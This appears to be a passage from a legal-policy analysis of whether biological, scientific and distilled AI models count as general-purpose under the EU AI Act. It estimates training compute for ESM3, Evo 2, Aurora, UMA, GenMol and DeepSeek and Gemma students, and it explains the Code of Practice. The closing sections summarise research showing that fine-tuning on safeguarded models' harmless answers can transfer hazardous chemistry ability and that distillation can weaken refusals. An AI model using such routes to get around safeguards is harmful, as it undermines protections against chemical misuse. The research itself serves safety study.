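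The word "exceptionally" is a further obstacle, as it suits one unusual model better than a whole class. Hopkins wants the Commission to issue general guidance for biological models, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and miss models that nobody brings to its attention. That aim is sensible, but if most large biological models qualified, it would be hard to call them exceptions.

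Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for placing a general-purpose model in the stricter tier, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. This suggests that a general-purpose model can handle them, but it doesn't settle whether a genome model such as Evo 2 counts as general-purpose, because the wording would fit a chatbot that also reads DNA just as well.

The ability tests that Burden and colleagues propose would probably exclude ESM3 at the first step, but Evo 2 might pass that step because it can learn from examples.

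Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act". They blame both the vague definition and the Commission's narrow interpretation of it. Their compute error doesn't undermine this conclusion, and correcting it strengthens the conclusion for the open version, which meets neither half of the criterion. They also cite *Biological Tools and the EU AI Act* by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, published in January 2025. That analysis, which predates the Commission's Guidelines, concluded that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one domain.

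The Commission would probably treat every version of ESM3 and Evo 2 as out of scope today. A court that relied on recital 98 could disagree, and Evo 2 40B would be the best test case. It was trained with enough compute and data, performs a range of tasks, and can learn new tasks from examples. The open version of ESM3 has little chance of qualifying, and the large version has a somewhat weaker claim than Evo 2 40B because its tasks all concern proteins and it accepts only fixed kinds of input.

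### Who would be responsible, and does free release matter?

EvolutionaryScale announced in *ESM3* (January 2025) that it was opening Forge, its online service, to scientists in academia and industry, at first as a free preview. Biohub, the research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund, now presents the ESM3 model on its website, offers access through Forge, and links to the code and weights. Biohub therefore looks like the current provider, but a web page doesn't establish who has taken over the legal responsibility.

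A provider can't avoid the Act just by giving a model away, because under Article 3(10) a model is available on the market if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge. EvolutionaryScale was a company offering its technology to industry, so its supply of ESM3 was very probably commercial even while the service was free. The Arc Institute's position is less clear. EU product law can treat a non-profit as commercially active, but publishing a research model for everyone to use is not an obvious example. If a company supplied Evo 2 as part of its own business, that supply would be easier to classify as commercial.

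The exclusion in Article 2(6) for models built solely for scientific research could also cover Evo 2. Hopkins considers it too narrow to cover the large version of ESM3, which also has commercial uses. Biohub's description of ESM3 supports her view, since it mentions applications in medicine and clean energy, as well as specialised versions for drug design. Evo 2's developers have a stronger argument because they released it mainly as a resource for scientists. But their open-source licence lets companies use it, and researchers have already suggested applications in livestock breeding.

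Qureshi and colleagues report that ESM3's code and weights come under a mix of non-commercial and more permissive licences. A non-commercial licence limits what users may do, but it doesn't make the provider's own activity non-commercial. It could increase the provider's duties, because the exemptions for open-source models require a licence that allows free use. If the open version of ESM3 were general-purpose and its licence ruled out commercial use, its provider would have to prepare the full technical documentation.

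Evo 2's developers would have much less to do. They have published the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence, so they would probably need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which is already public. Evo 2 first appeared in February 2025 and ESM3 was available before that, so providers of these original versions would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time would not apply to the 20-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 if it reached the EU market after 2 August 2025.

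Only models in the systemic-risk tier must be tested for biological hazards. Evo 2 40B would need more than four times its training compute to reach that tier's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the large version of ESM3 would need more than nine times. Even if both models were general-purpose, they would be in that tier only if the Commission placed them there by a separate decision.

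## Do weather, chemistry, materials and other scientific models count?

A scientific model that outputs forecasts, forces or molecules almost certainly falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model today. Two examples in the European Commission's Guidelines support this reading. In one, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model specifically for playing chess or video games, and in the other, the same amount for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

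The Commission treats the two models alike. Each was trained with ten times the compute that the indicative criterion requires, but a model still fails the criterion if it can't generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission adds that if the model "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks", this confirms the result.

That second reason depends on the model being narrow, and the Commission doesn't say that every model of a physical system is. If one performed a wide range of distinct tasks, the exception clause would make it general-purpose whatever its output looked like. This matters for scientific "foundation models", which developers train broadly and then apply to many jobs. Three of them, for the Earth system, atoms and drug molecules, show how hard the exception is to meet.

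### Aurora: weather, air quality, waves and cyclones

Microsoft's Aurora takes in the state of the atmosphere as a grid of numbers, such as temperature, wind and pressure, and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, report that they pre-trained it on more than a million hours of data and then fine-tuned it for four jobs:

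- five-day air pollution forecasts, which matched or beat Europe's Copernicus service on 74 per cent of targets;
- ten-day ocean wave forecasts, which matched or beat the leading conventional model on 86 per cent;
- five-day tropical cyclone tracks, which beat seven forecasting centres on every target;
- ten-day high-resolution weather forecasts, which beat the best conventional model on 92 per cent.

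Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. Pre-training took about two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia A100 chips, so under the Commission's assumptions for that chip:

C = 32 × 1.512 × 10^6 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning adds to the total, but Bodnar and colleagues report that it takes much less compute than pretraining. Aurora therefore fails the indicative criterion on both compute and modality.

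Aurora could qualify only under the exception clause. It is competent enough, given those results, but the difficulty is that no single copy does all four jobs. The air pollution version is a separate download, which *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) examines on its own. Microsoft's team had to extend the design for the wave version because wave data have gaps over land and sea ice.

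This shows a difference between a foundation model and a general-purpose one. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats the two terms as one category and uses a common definition, under which the model "can be adapted" to a wide range of tasks. The Act requires the model to be capable of competently performing them. Before fine-tuning, Aurora meets the "can be adapted" definition much more easily than the Act's.

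Microsoft couldn't rely on this entirely, because the Commission counts a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model and might add the four versions together. But that rule is about how long a provider's duties last, and using it to count tasks would be a stretch. Even taken together, the four jobs are closely related. *MAUSAM* (2025), an outside comparison of forecasting models, describes Aurora's extra jobs as "other weather-related tasks". So the exception clause very probably doesn't apply.

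Aurora also shows the problem with taking recital 98 literally. It has more than a billion parameters, and its training is a form of self-supervision because predicting the next time step from past data needs no human labels. If a million hours is "a large amount of data", Aurora should be considered general under the recital, yet few people would call a weather forecaster general-purpose. A court that relied on recital 98 to include a genome model such as Evo 2 would have to explain why Aurora was different, most likely by pointing out that Aurora took much less compute.

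### UMA: forces between atoms

Chemists and materials scientists often need to know how strongly atoms push and pull on each other. The standard way to calculate this, density functional theory, is accurate but slow, and the calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. Meta's Universal Models for Atoms (UMA) approximate the same calculation, often in less than a second. Meta trained them on 459 million atomic structures from five areas: materials, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals, and the porous solids called metal-organic frameworks (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025, *UMA*).

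The medium-sized version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Its compute is a good illustration of how far the Commission's two methods can diverge. Training took 128 Nvidia H200 chips for 14 days and then 256 for another 14. With the Commission's usual figures for peak speed and utilisation, the hardware-based method gives:

C = 4.64 × 10^8 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

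That is more than twice the threshold. Counting operations gives a very different answer. UMA reuses each parameter for every pair of neighbouring atoms, so Wood and colleagues replace the usual 6 with about 270 operations per parameter per atom. The first stage of training processed about 9.2 × 10^10 atoms:

C ≈ 270 × 5 × 10^7 × 9.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The second stage considers up to ten times as many neighbours and needs an extra pass to calculate the forces, but the total is still unlikely to be much above 10^22 FLOP. Wood and colleagues also put their pre-training budget at around 10^22 FLOP.

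The count of operations is more trustworthy than the estimate from chip-hours, because UMA's developers checked their formula against a direct count in the code. The count implies that the chips ran at less than 1 per cent of their peak speed in the first stage. The Commission's assumption of 50 per cent comes from examples of language and image models and evidently doesn't suit this kind of network. An official who screened scientific models by their published chip-hours could therefore flag UMA by mistake.

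UMA therefore fails the indicative criterion on compute, and on modality because it outputs numbers. Recital 98 gives less support for classifying UMA as general-purpose than it does for Aurora, because UMA learnt from labelled examples. Each structure in its training data came with a precalculated energy and forces.

UMA has an advantage over Aurora under the exception clause because a single set of weights covers all five areas, mostly without fine-tuning. It is also competent. On a test of finding how molecules settle on a catalyst's surface, the medium version succeeded 72 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the best earlier model. Specialised models can still beat some versions of UMA in their own field. In *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026), a 20-million-parameter model for polymers had smaller errors than two small UMA versions with 291 million parameters.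 But the Act requires competence, which a model can have without being the best.

Wood and colleagues call the medium version of UMA "the most general-purpose model of the family", by which they mean that it suits more kinds of simulation than the other versions do. In every simulation, UMA provides an energy, the forces on each atom and sometimes the stress on the material, and other software handles the rest of the simulation.

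### GenMol: designing molecules

GenMol, from Nvidia, proposes new drug molecules. It represents a molecule as a string of letters and symbols and, like the protein model ESM3, learnt by filling in hidden parts. Lee, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *GenMol*, used the standard configuration of BERT, an older language model design, which implies roughly 90 million parameters. Training took about five hours on eight A100 chips:

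C = 8 × 18,000 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The threshold is more than 4,000 times higher. GenMol also does not meet the modality criterion, unless its strings count as text. The argument for treating protein sequences as a language would apply to these strings too, with the same weaknesses.

None of the Commission's ten examples quite fits GenMol, because it designs things and doesn't model how a physical system behaves. Lee and colleagues call it a "generalist" and stress that one set of weights does everything without fine-tuning. Their tests cover:

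- inventing molecules from scratch;
- completing a molecule around given fragments, in five variants;
- searching for molecules with a desired property, in 23 variants;
- improving a given molecule so that it binds better to a target protein, in 30 variants.

Counting every variant gives 59 tasks, but most variants shouldn't count as separate tasks. The 30 variants of the last task are the same task run on five proteins, with three starting molecules for each and two rules about how similar the result must be. Lee and colleagues say that two of the five ways to complete a molecule "correspond to the same task" in GenMol, and their scores are identical. A third way adds random attachment points and then runs a fourth. A provider could describe the same model as having 59 tasks or one, so the exception clause can't work without a way to decide what counts as a separate task.

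### What makes two tasks distinct?

Differences in output can't be the test for counting a model's tasks, because a chatbot model, whose output is always text, would then have only one. UMA and GenMol would also have one each under this test, while Aurora would have several, because pollution levels and wave heights are different quantities.

Another possible test is whether different people use the results. This favours counting UMA as general-purpose, since its calculations matter for drugs, batteries and computer chips. But a plain temperature forecast also has many kinds of user. The definition already requires that companies can integrate the model into a variety of applications, so "distinct tasks" would add almost nothing if it only meant a variety of customers.

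Asking whether the tasks need different skills is closer to what generality ordinarily means, and to the ability tests that Burden and colleagues proposed, but it is hard to apply to a neural network. One might look for transfer, assuming that if learning one task helps with another, both use the same skill. Aurora's pre-training improved its pollution forecasts by 54 per cent on average compared with training from scratch, which suggests that much of pollution forecasting is weather forecasting. UMA's results are harder to interpret. When Wood and colleagues trained small networks of the ordinary design on all five areas, they always did worse than networks trained on one. A large network mostly did better with all five. If transfer were the test, the five areas would be separate tasks for a small model and a single task for a large one. Language models also benefit from training on mixed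 subjects, yet law and cooking are still considered different tasks.

A more workable test would be whether an expert in one task would have to learn something substantial to do the other. Forecasting air quality takes chemistry that a wave forecaster doesn't need, so those tasks are distinct. Tracking a cyclone with Aurora is barely a separate task from forecasting the weather, because a simple program finds the lowest air pressure in each successive forecast. By this test, Aurora has about three tasks and GenMol has two or three. UMA has at most five, and fewer if we ignore differences that come only from the settings of the method it imitates.

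The Commission treats chess and video games as one narrow set of tasks, so it may not accept this test. The two views can still lead to the same result, because a model that plays both has only two tasks. A model that played hundreds of unrelated games would be much harder to dismiss as narrow.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines general-purpose AI partly by how varied its tasks are, and contrasts it with AI that is "specialized for one specific function or domain". This definition would exclude any model confined to one science, however many tasks it could perform. It draws on the AI Act, but the Act doesn't use the word "domain" in this context, and a court might hesitate to add it.

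| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Indicative criterion | Exception clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | About 7 × 10^21, before fine-tuning | Fails on compute and modality | Very probably doesn't apply |
| UMA, medium | 1.4 billion | Roughly 10^22 or less | Fails on compute and modality | Probably doesn't apply |
| GenMol | About 90 million | About 2 × 10^19 | Fails on compute and modality | Very probably doesn't apply |

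To have a real claim to being general-purpose, a scientific model would need to work across fields with a single set of weights, for example by forecasting storms, simulating alloys and designing enzymes. Developers would most likely build one from a language model, as they have done for chemistry, and such a model can meet the criterion as other language models do, because it generates text.

### The same rule for very different dangers

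Leaving out weather models barely reduces safety. An inaccurate cyclone forecast could kill people, but the ordinary duties for general-purpose models don't require anyone to check forecasts. Deliberate misuse is hard to imagine. Aurora's pollution forecasts would be little help to an attacker trying to predict where a toxic gas would drift, because their grid squares are about 44 kilometres wide at the equator, and ordinary wind forecasts are already public.

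UMA is a little more worrying. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that "potential misuses exist" and say they chose training data meant for beneficial applications. That is a weak safeguard, because the forces between atoms follow the same rules in a medicine and a poison. But UMA only evaluates structures that someone else has proposed.

GenMol proposes molecular structures by searching for a property the user chooses. The user supplies a score for that property, and the search keeps the pieces of molecules that score well. The method doesn't require the property to be benign, and Lee and colleagues concede that GenMol could generate harmful drugs "if used maliciously". They suggest including toxicity in the score, removing toxic fragments from the starting material, or filtering the results. These safeguards are separate from the model, so a person who runs it on their own computer could leave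 them out. How much a molecule generator would help a poisoner also depends on whether they could make the substance.

The Code of Practice lists chemical weapons among the risks that providers in the systemic-risk tier should assess. But the modality test excludes GenMol, as it does Aurora, because the test depends on the form of a model's output and not on how dangerous the model is. A molecule generator that also described its designs in English would pass the test without being any more dangerous.

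Changing the modality test alone wouldn't make GenMol count as a general-purpose AI model. Nvidia trained it with 40 chip-hours, and a compute threshold low enough to include it would also cover a vast number of small models that give no reason for concern.

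## Does a small model distilled from a larger one count?

Like any other language model, a small one distilled from a larger model normally counts as general-purpose if its own training took more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the larger model. But compute is a weaker guide for distilled models, because distillation can give a small model abilities that would otherwise take far more training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds such as the one in Article 51. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that these thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and similar techniques advance.

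Many companies that distil their own models sell both a flagship model and a cheaper "mini" version. On one reading of the Guidelines, the two are a single model, so if the flagship is in the systemic-risk tier, the mini would be too.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. There are two main ways to do this.

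The simpler way is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, often writing out its reasoning, and the developer usually discards the bad answers. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as it would learn from text written by people. The developer needs only the teacher's output, so a company can distil another company's model through an ordinary paid service.

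The other way uses the teacher's output probabilities. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token it could produce next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent, "Sydney" 7 per cent and everything else 3 per cent. A written answer would contain only the word "Canberra", but the probabilities also tell the student that Sydney is the most tempting mistake. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which developers often measure as:

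L = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. If the student gives Canberra 60 per cent, Sydney 30 per cent and everything else 10 per cent, L is about 0.23. L is zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly. The student learns more from each token this way, but the developer normally has to run its own copy of the teacher, so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or one with public weights.

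### Which compute counts

The European Commission counts only direct training compute towards 10^23 FLOP, but cumulative compute towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For a distilled student, paragraphs 118 to 122 of the Guidelines lead to these results:

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the student starts from | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes |
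| Generating private training data with the teacher | No | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible training data | No | No |
| Training the teacher | No | No |

Private training data includes generated data that the developer discards. If the teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

Recital 111 of the Act is broader than these rules because it lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count, without separating public data from private. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is a good reason to exclude text a developer finds on the web, but a poor one to exclude data the developer generated and published itself.

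The recital also covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". A company that trains a teacher to sell it, and only later distils it, didn't intend that training to enhance the student. But some companies build a very large model mainly to teach smaller ones, and the recital's wording seems to cover that training. The Commission excludes it without giving a reason, even though its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. There is a practical case for the exclusion, because without it any student of a frontier model would exceed 10^25 FLOP, however weak it was. A court could still follow the recital more closely and count the teacher's compute.

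Estimating the compute used to generate synthetic data can be difficult. A developer that buys the data, or generates it with another company's model, may not know that model's size or how many answers the supplier discarded. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have let such a developer use reasonable estimates if it documented its method. The final Guidelines don't repeat this allowance, and their usual 30 per cent error margin may be hard to meet with so little information.

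The Guidelines also don't say whether a teacher's output probabilities are "synthetic data". A teacher that only scores existing text writes nothing new, but it uses as much compute per token as one that writes: about two operations for each active parameter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, shows how much this can matter. It has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta reported about 22 trillion training tokens, so training it took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta distilled it from Behemoth, an unreleased model with 288 billion active parameters. If Behemoth scored all of those tokens, the compute was:

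C ≈ 2 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That alone would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. But Meta obtained most of the scores while it was still training Behemoth, so the same operations were also part of Behemoth's own training, and a teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. The Guidelines don't specify which rule takes precedence.

The Act can apply to a teacher model even if the company only uses it internally. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. Distilling a commercial student model could be such a process. If so, a large teacher would have its own duties in the systemic-risk tier.

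### DeepSeek's smallest student

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1.

The smallest student began as a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba had built that model on a general one with 1.54 billion parameters, which it trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula gives:

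C ≈ 6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The extra mathematics training adds a little more. Model D in the Commission's annex, which has the same number of parameters and tokens, exceeds the threshold.

DeepSeek's own step was tiny by comparison. Suppose each example was 10,000 tokens long, which is probably too generous, and DeepSeek used each one twice. That makes 1.6 × 10^10 tokens:

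C ≈ 6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the Qwen model. The student therefore meets the Commission's indicative criterion only because of Alibaba's training.

The distilled model could still fall under the exception if it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. DeepSeek's tests give some support for applying the exception. The model solved 83.9 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, it scored 33.8 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But it can hold a conversation and write ordinary text, so the Commission would more likely treat it as a weak general-purpose model than as a narrow one.

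No company seems to be responsible for the student in its distilled form, as with other lightly retrained models, because DeepSeek used far less than a third of the original compute and Alibaba wasn't involved in the distillation. If the same thing happened with a model released today, nobody would have to document what the student learnt from its teacher.

### An 8-billion-parameter student

Now suppose that a company trains a student with 8 billion parameters from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens that a teacher wrote:

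C ≈ 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The student generates language and exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the criterion. Whether it also exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends almost entirely on the teacher. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters uses 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, to generate 4 trillion tokens. A teacher with 2 trillion active parameters uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to generate the same number.

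| How the company gets the 4 trillion tokens | Compute for the data (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 400 billion active parameters, all text kept | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Same teacher, a quarter of the text kept | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Teacher with 2 trillion active parameters, all text kept | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
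| Same large teacher, company publishes all the text | Doesn't count | 1.9 × 10^23 | No |

If the company keeps all the text, the student crosses the threshold once the teacher has about 1.2 trillion active parameters. A smaller teacher is enough if the company filters the text strictly.

The rule has some odd effects. The company could take its student below the threshold by publishing the data, without changing the student. This might encourage openness, though a company with a strong teacher has good commercial reasons to keep the teacher's answers private. If the company trained five students on the same private data, all the compute used to generate the data would apparently count towards each of them. Companies also rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, and they may not know how much compute was used to generate any one part of it.

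Even if the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider could probably rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, because a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to match the most advanced ones. The Commission considers benchmark results, the number of parameters and how far the model exceeds the threshold. Here the excess is modest and comes from the compute used to run the teacher. The stricter duties would still apply until the Commission accepted the rebuttal.

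### A student below the threshold

Google's Gemma 3 270M has 270 million parameters and belongs to a family that Google trains with distillation. Google gives 6 trillion training tokens for it:

C ≈ 6 × 2.7 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a tenth of the threshold, and the model would need to be trained on around 62 trillion tokens to reach it. The model also has far fewer than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. Google presents it as a base for narrow tasks such as sorting messages or extracting names from documents. Considered on its own, it is very unlikely to count as general-purpose.

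Counting the teacher's compute could not make the model general-purpose. If a teacher with 2 trillion active parameters had generated all 6 trillion tokens, the cumulative compute would be about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

The case for counting slightly larger student models as general-purpose is stronger. A model with 4 billion parameters can train on 4 trillion tokens and stay just below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Model A in the Commission's annex, which is also below the threshold, has the same size and token count as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini partly on text from larger models, and reported in 2024 that it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A model that can do what GPT-3.5 did could reasonably be considered general-purpose, regardless of its training compute.

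The exception clause allows for this. One of the Commission's out-of-scope examples is a language model that took 10^22 FLOP to train and can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The AI Office's draft had a similar example, with 10^20 FLOP and no condition about ability. The added condition suggests that a language model below the threshold could count if it were capable enough, and a well-distilled model is the most likely to be.

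It is still unclear how capable a distilled model must be to count as general-purpose. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell well short on the capability tests that Burden and colleagues proposed. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model passed, but its compute is also well above the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A distilled model that passed the tests with compute below the threshold would be the clearest case for the exception.

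### Is a company's "mini" the same model as its flagship?

Paragraph 23 of the Guidelines lists three techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins: distillation, quantisation (storing a model's parameters at lower precision) and merging the weights of several models. The European Commission therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider does downstream of that run, before or after release, is part of the same model.

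Orrick reads this to mean that a provider's later work on its own model never creates a new one. If that reading covers all distillation, a small model that a provider distils from its flagship is a later stage of the flagship and falls in the same tier. Clifford Chance (2025) is more cautious and says the Guidelines only partly answer what counts as a new model.

The broad reading could also help providers, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their entire lifecycle. A company could therefore distil a small model from an older, larger one in 2026 and claim the August 2027 deadline for it. Clifford Chance notes that the Act is unclear about whether later modifications put that deadline at risk.

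On a narrower reading, a student trained from scratch is a new model because it has its own large pre-training run. A footnote to paragraph 23 defines such a run as the foundational training that builds a model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 4 trillion tokens fits that definition.

The AI Office's draft said that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. It also treated a company's modified version of its own model as distinct if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. The final Guidelines contain neither rule. The Commission clearly meant to drop the compute thresholds for a company's changes to its own model, but it is less clear whether it meant to treat models with separate pre-training runs as one model.

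The accounting rules support the narrower reading. If every student were part of its teacher's model, the teacher's training would already be in the total, and excluding it would have little point. Paragraph 122 excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently expects them to be different models in some cases. The phrase can hardly mean that a company may subtract its flagship's own pre-training whenever it distils the flagship, because any company could then leave the tier by distilling.

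The two sets of rules fit together best if the answer depends on where the student's weights come from:

- **The company shrinks the flagship.** It might remove some of the flagship's parameters and then use distillation to repair the damage. The mini starts from the flagship's weights, so it is the same model under paragraph 23, and the flagship's compute counts under paragraph 121 as well. It inherits the tier.
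- **The company trains the mini from scratch.** The mini has its own pre-training run and its own compute total. It probably doesn't inherit the tier.
- **The company retrains an older small model on the flagship's answers.** The result belongs to the small model's lifecycle, and the small model's tier applies unless the added compute takes it over 10^25 FLOP.

This approach also suits the purpose of the tier, which is to cover models that match the most advanced ones. Placing Gemma 3 270M there just because its teacher qualified would be strange. But paragraph 23 mentions distillation without making any of these distinctions, so a cautious provider would ask the AI Office before treating its small distilled model as separate.

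Measuring behaviour would often give a different answer. If a mini model scored one level lower than its flagship on each of the four abilities that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to measure, the distance between them would be 4. A distance that large would suggest that the mini is a new model, even if the company had made it by shrinking the flagship.

### What the Code of Practice requires for a mini

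A smaller version of a flagship model in the systemic-risk tier may need less compliance work than the flagship. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has no separate category for distilled or derived models, but it recognises that one model can have many versions and reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those that many people use. A company can't leave a smaller, cheaper version out of the assessment just because its flagship is more capable, since the smaller version may have the most users.

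To use the lighter rules, a provider first needs a "safe reference model", which would usually be the flagship. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the assessment or report. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

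The mini then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question, such as biological weapons:

1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference model.
2. The mini scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

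If the mini qualifies, its provider does not have to commission outside evaluations for that risk or give independent researchers free access to the model. If it qualifies for every systemic risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The provider must still identify the risks, justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office and report serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the work it had skipped.

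The Code separately exempts a model from its cybersecurity measures if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This makes sense, because there is little reason to guard a weak model closely when anyone can download a better one. Many mini models will qualify.

The lighter rules are much less useful to a company that distils someone else's model. Samwald and colleagues assume that a provider knows its own models well enough. They assume the same about another company's model only if the company distilling it has access to all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A company that only got answers through a paid service wouldn't have that access.

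A small distilled model should normally meet the benchmark condition, because student models tend to be weaker than their teachers. The condition on differences is harder to meet. A student can be less capable than its teacher and still be more dangerous to release, for example if it no longer refuses harmful requests that the teacher would refuse, or if the company publishes its weights after keeping the teacher's private.

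### What students keep

DeepSeek's results show how much of a larger model's ability a distilled model can keep. R1 is old, but DeepSeek tested it and the models distilled from it in the same way, so their scores are easy to compare. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | General mathematics (MATH-500) | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
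|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14-billion student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7-billion student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability on all four tests. The smallest student kept R1's ability in general mathematics but lost most of the rest. On the science questions, R1 scored 46.5 points above guessing and the smallest student scored 8.8, about a fifth as much. One likely reason is that a small model can learn a method of reasoning more easily than it can store many facts. If so, very small students should contribute less to hazards that depend on specialist knowledge.

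DeepSeek also used large-scale reinforcement learning, instead of distillation, to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the competition problems, while the distilled student of the same size solved 72.6 per cent. Training on a strong teacher's answers took less compute and produced better results, which is the main reason to doubt that a student's training compute is a good measure of its ability.

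Hazardous abilities can pass to a student model even when the teacher refuses to discuss them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked safeguarded frontier models harmless questions from areas of chemistry close to a dangerous one, then trained open models on the answers. On tasks about making and handling hazardous chemicals, this closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open model and a frontier model without safeguards. A stronger teacher and more data increased the effect. The Code's security measures would do little to prevent this, because they protect a model's weights and not the answers it gives to customers.

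Distillation can instead remove hazardous knowledge, depending on the student model's starting weights. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" a subject, but the knowledge often remains hidden in its parameters, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained students with random starting weights on the outputs of models that had undergone unlearning. The students copied the teachers' visible behaviour without acquiring the hidden ability. In tests with language and arithmetic, a related method was as hard to reverse as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. DeepSeek's students started with the trained weights of Qwen or Llama, so distillation could only add to or overwrite the knowledge already in them.

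Distillation often preserves ability better than safety behaviour. DeepSeek built one of its larger student models on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that the student was less safe than the original Llama model. Training on DeepSeek's examples improved its reasoning but apparently weakened its refusals.

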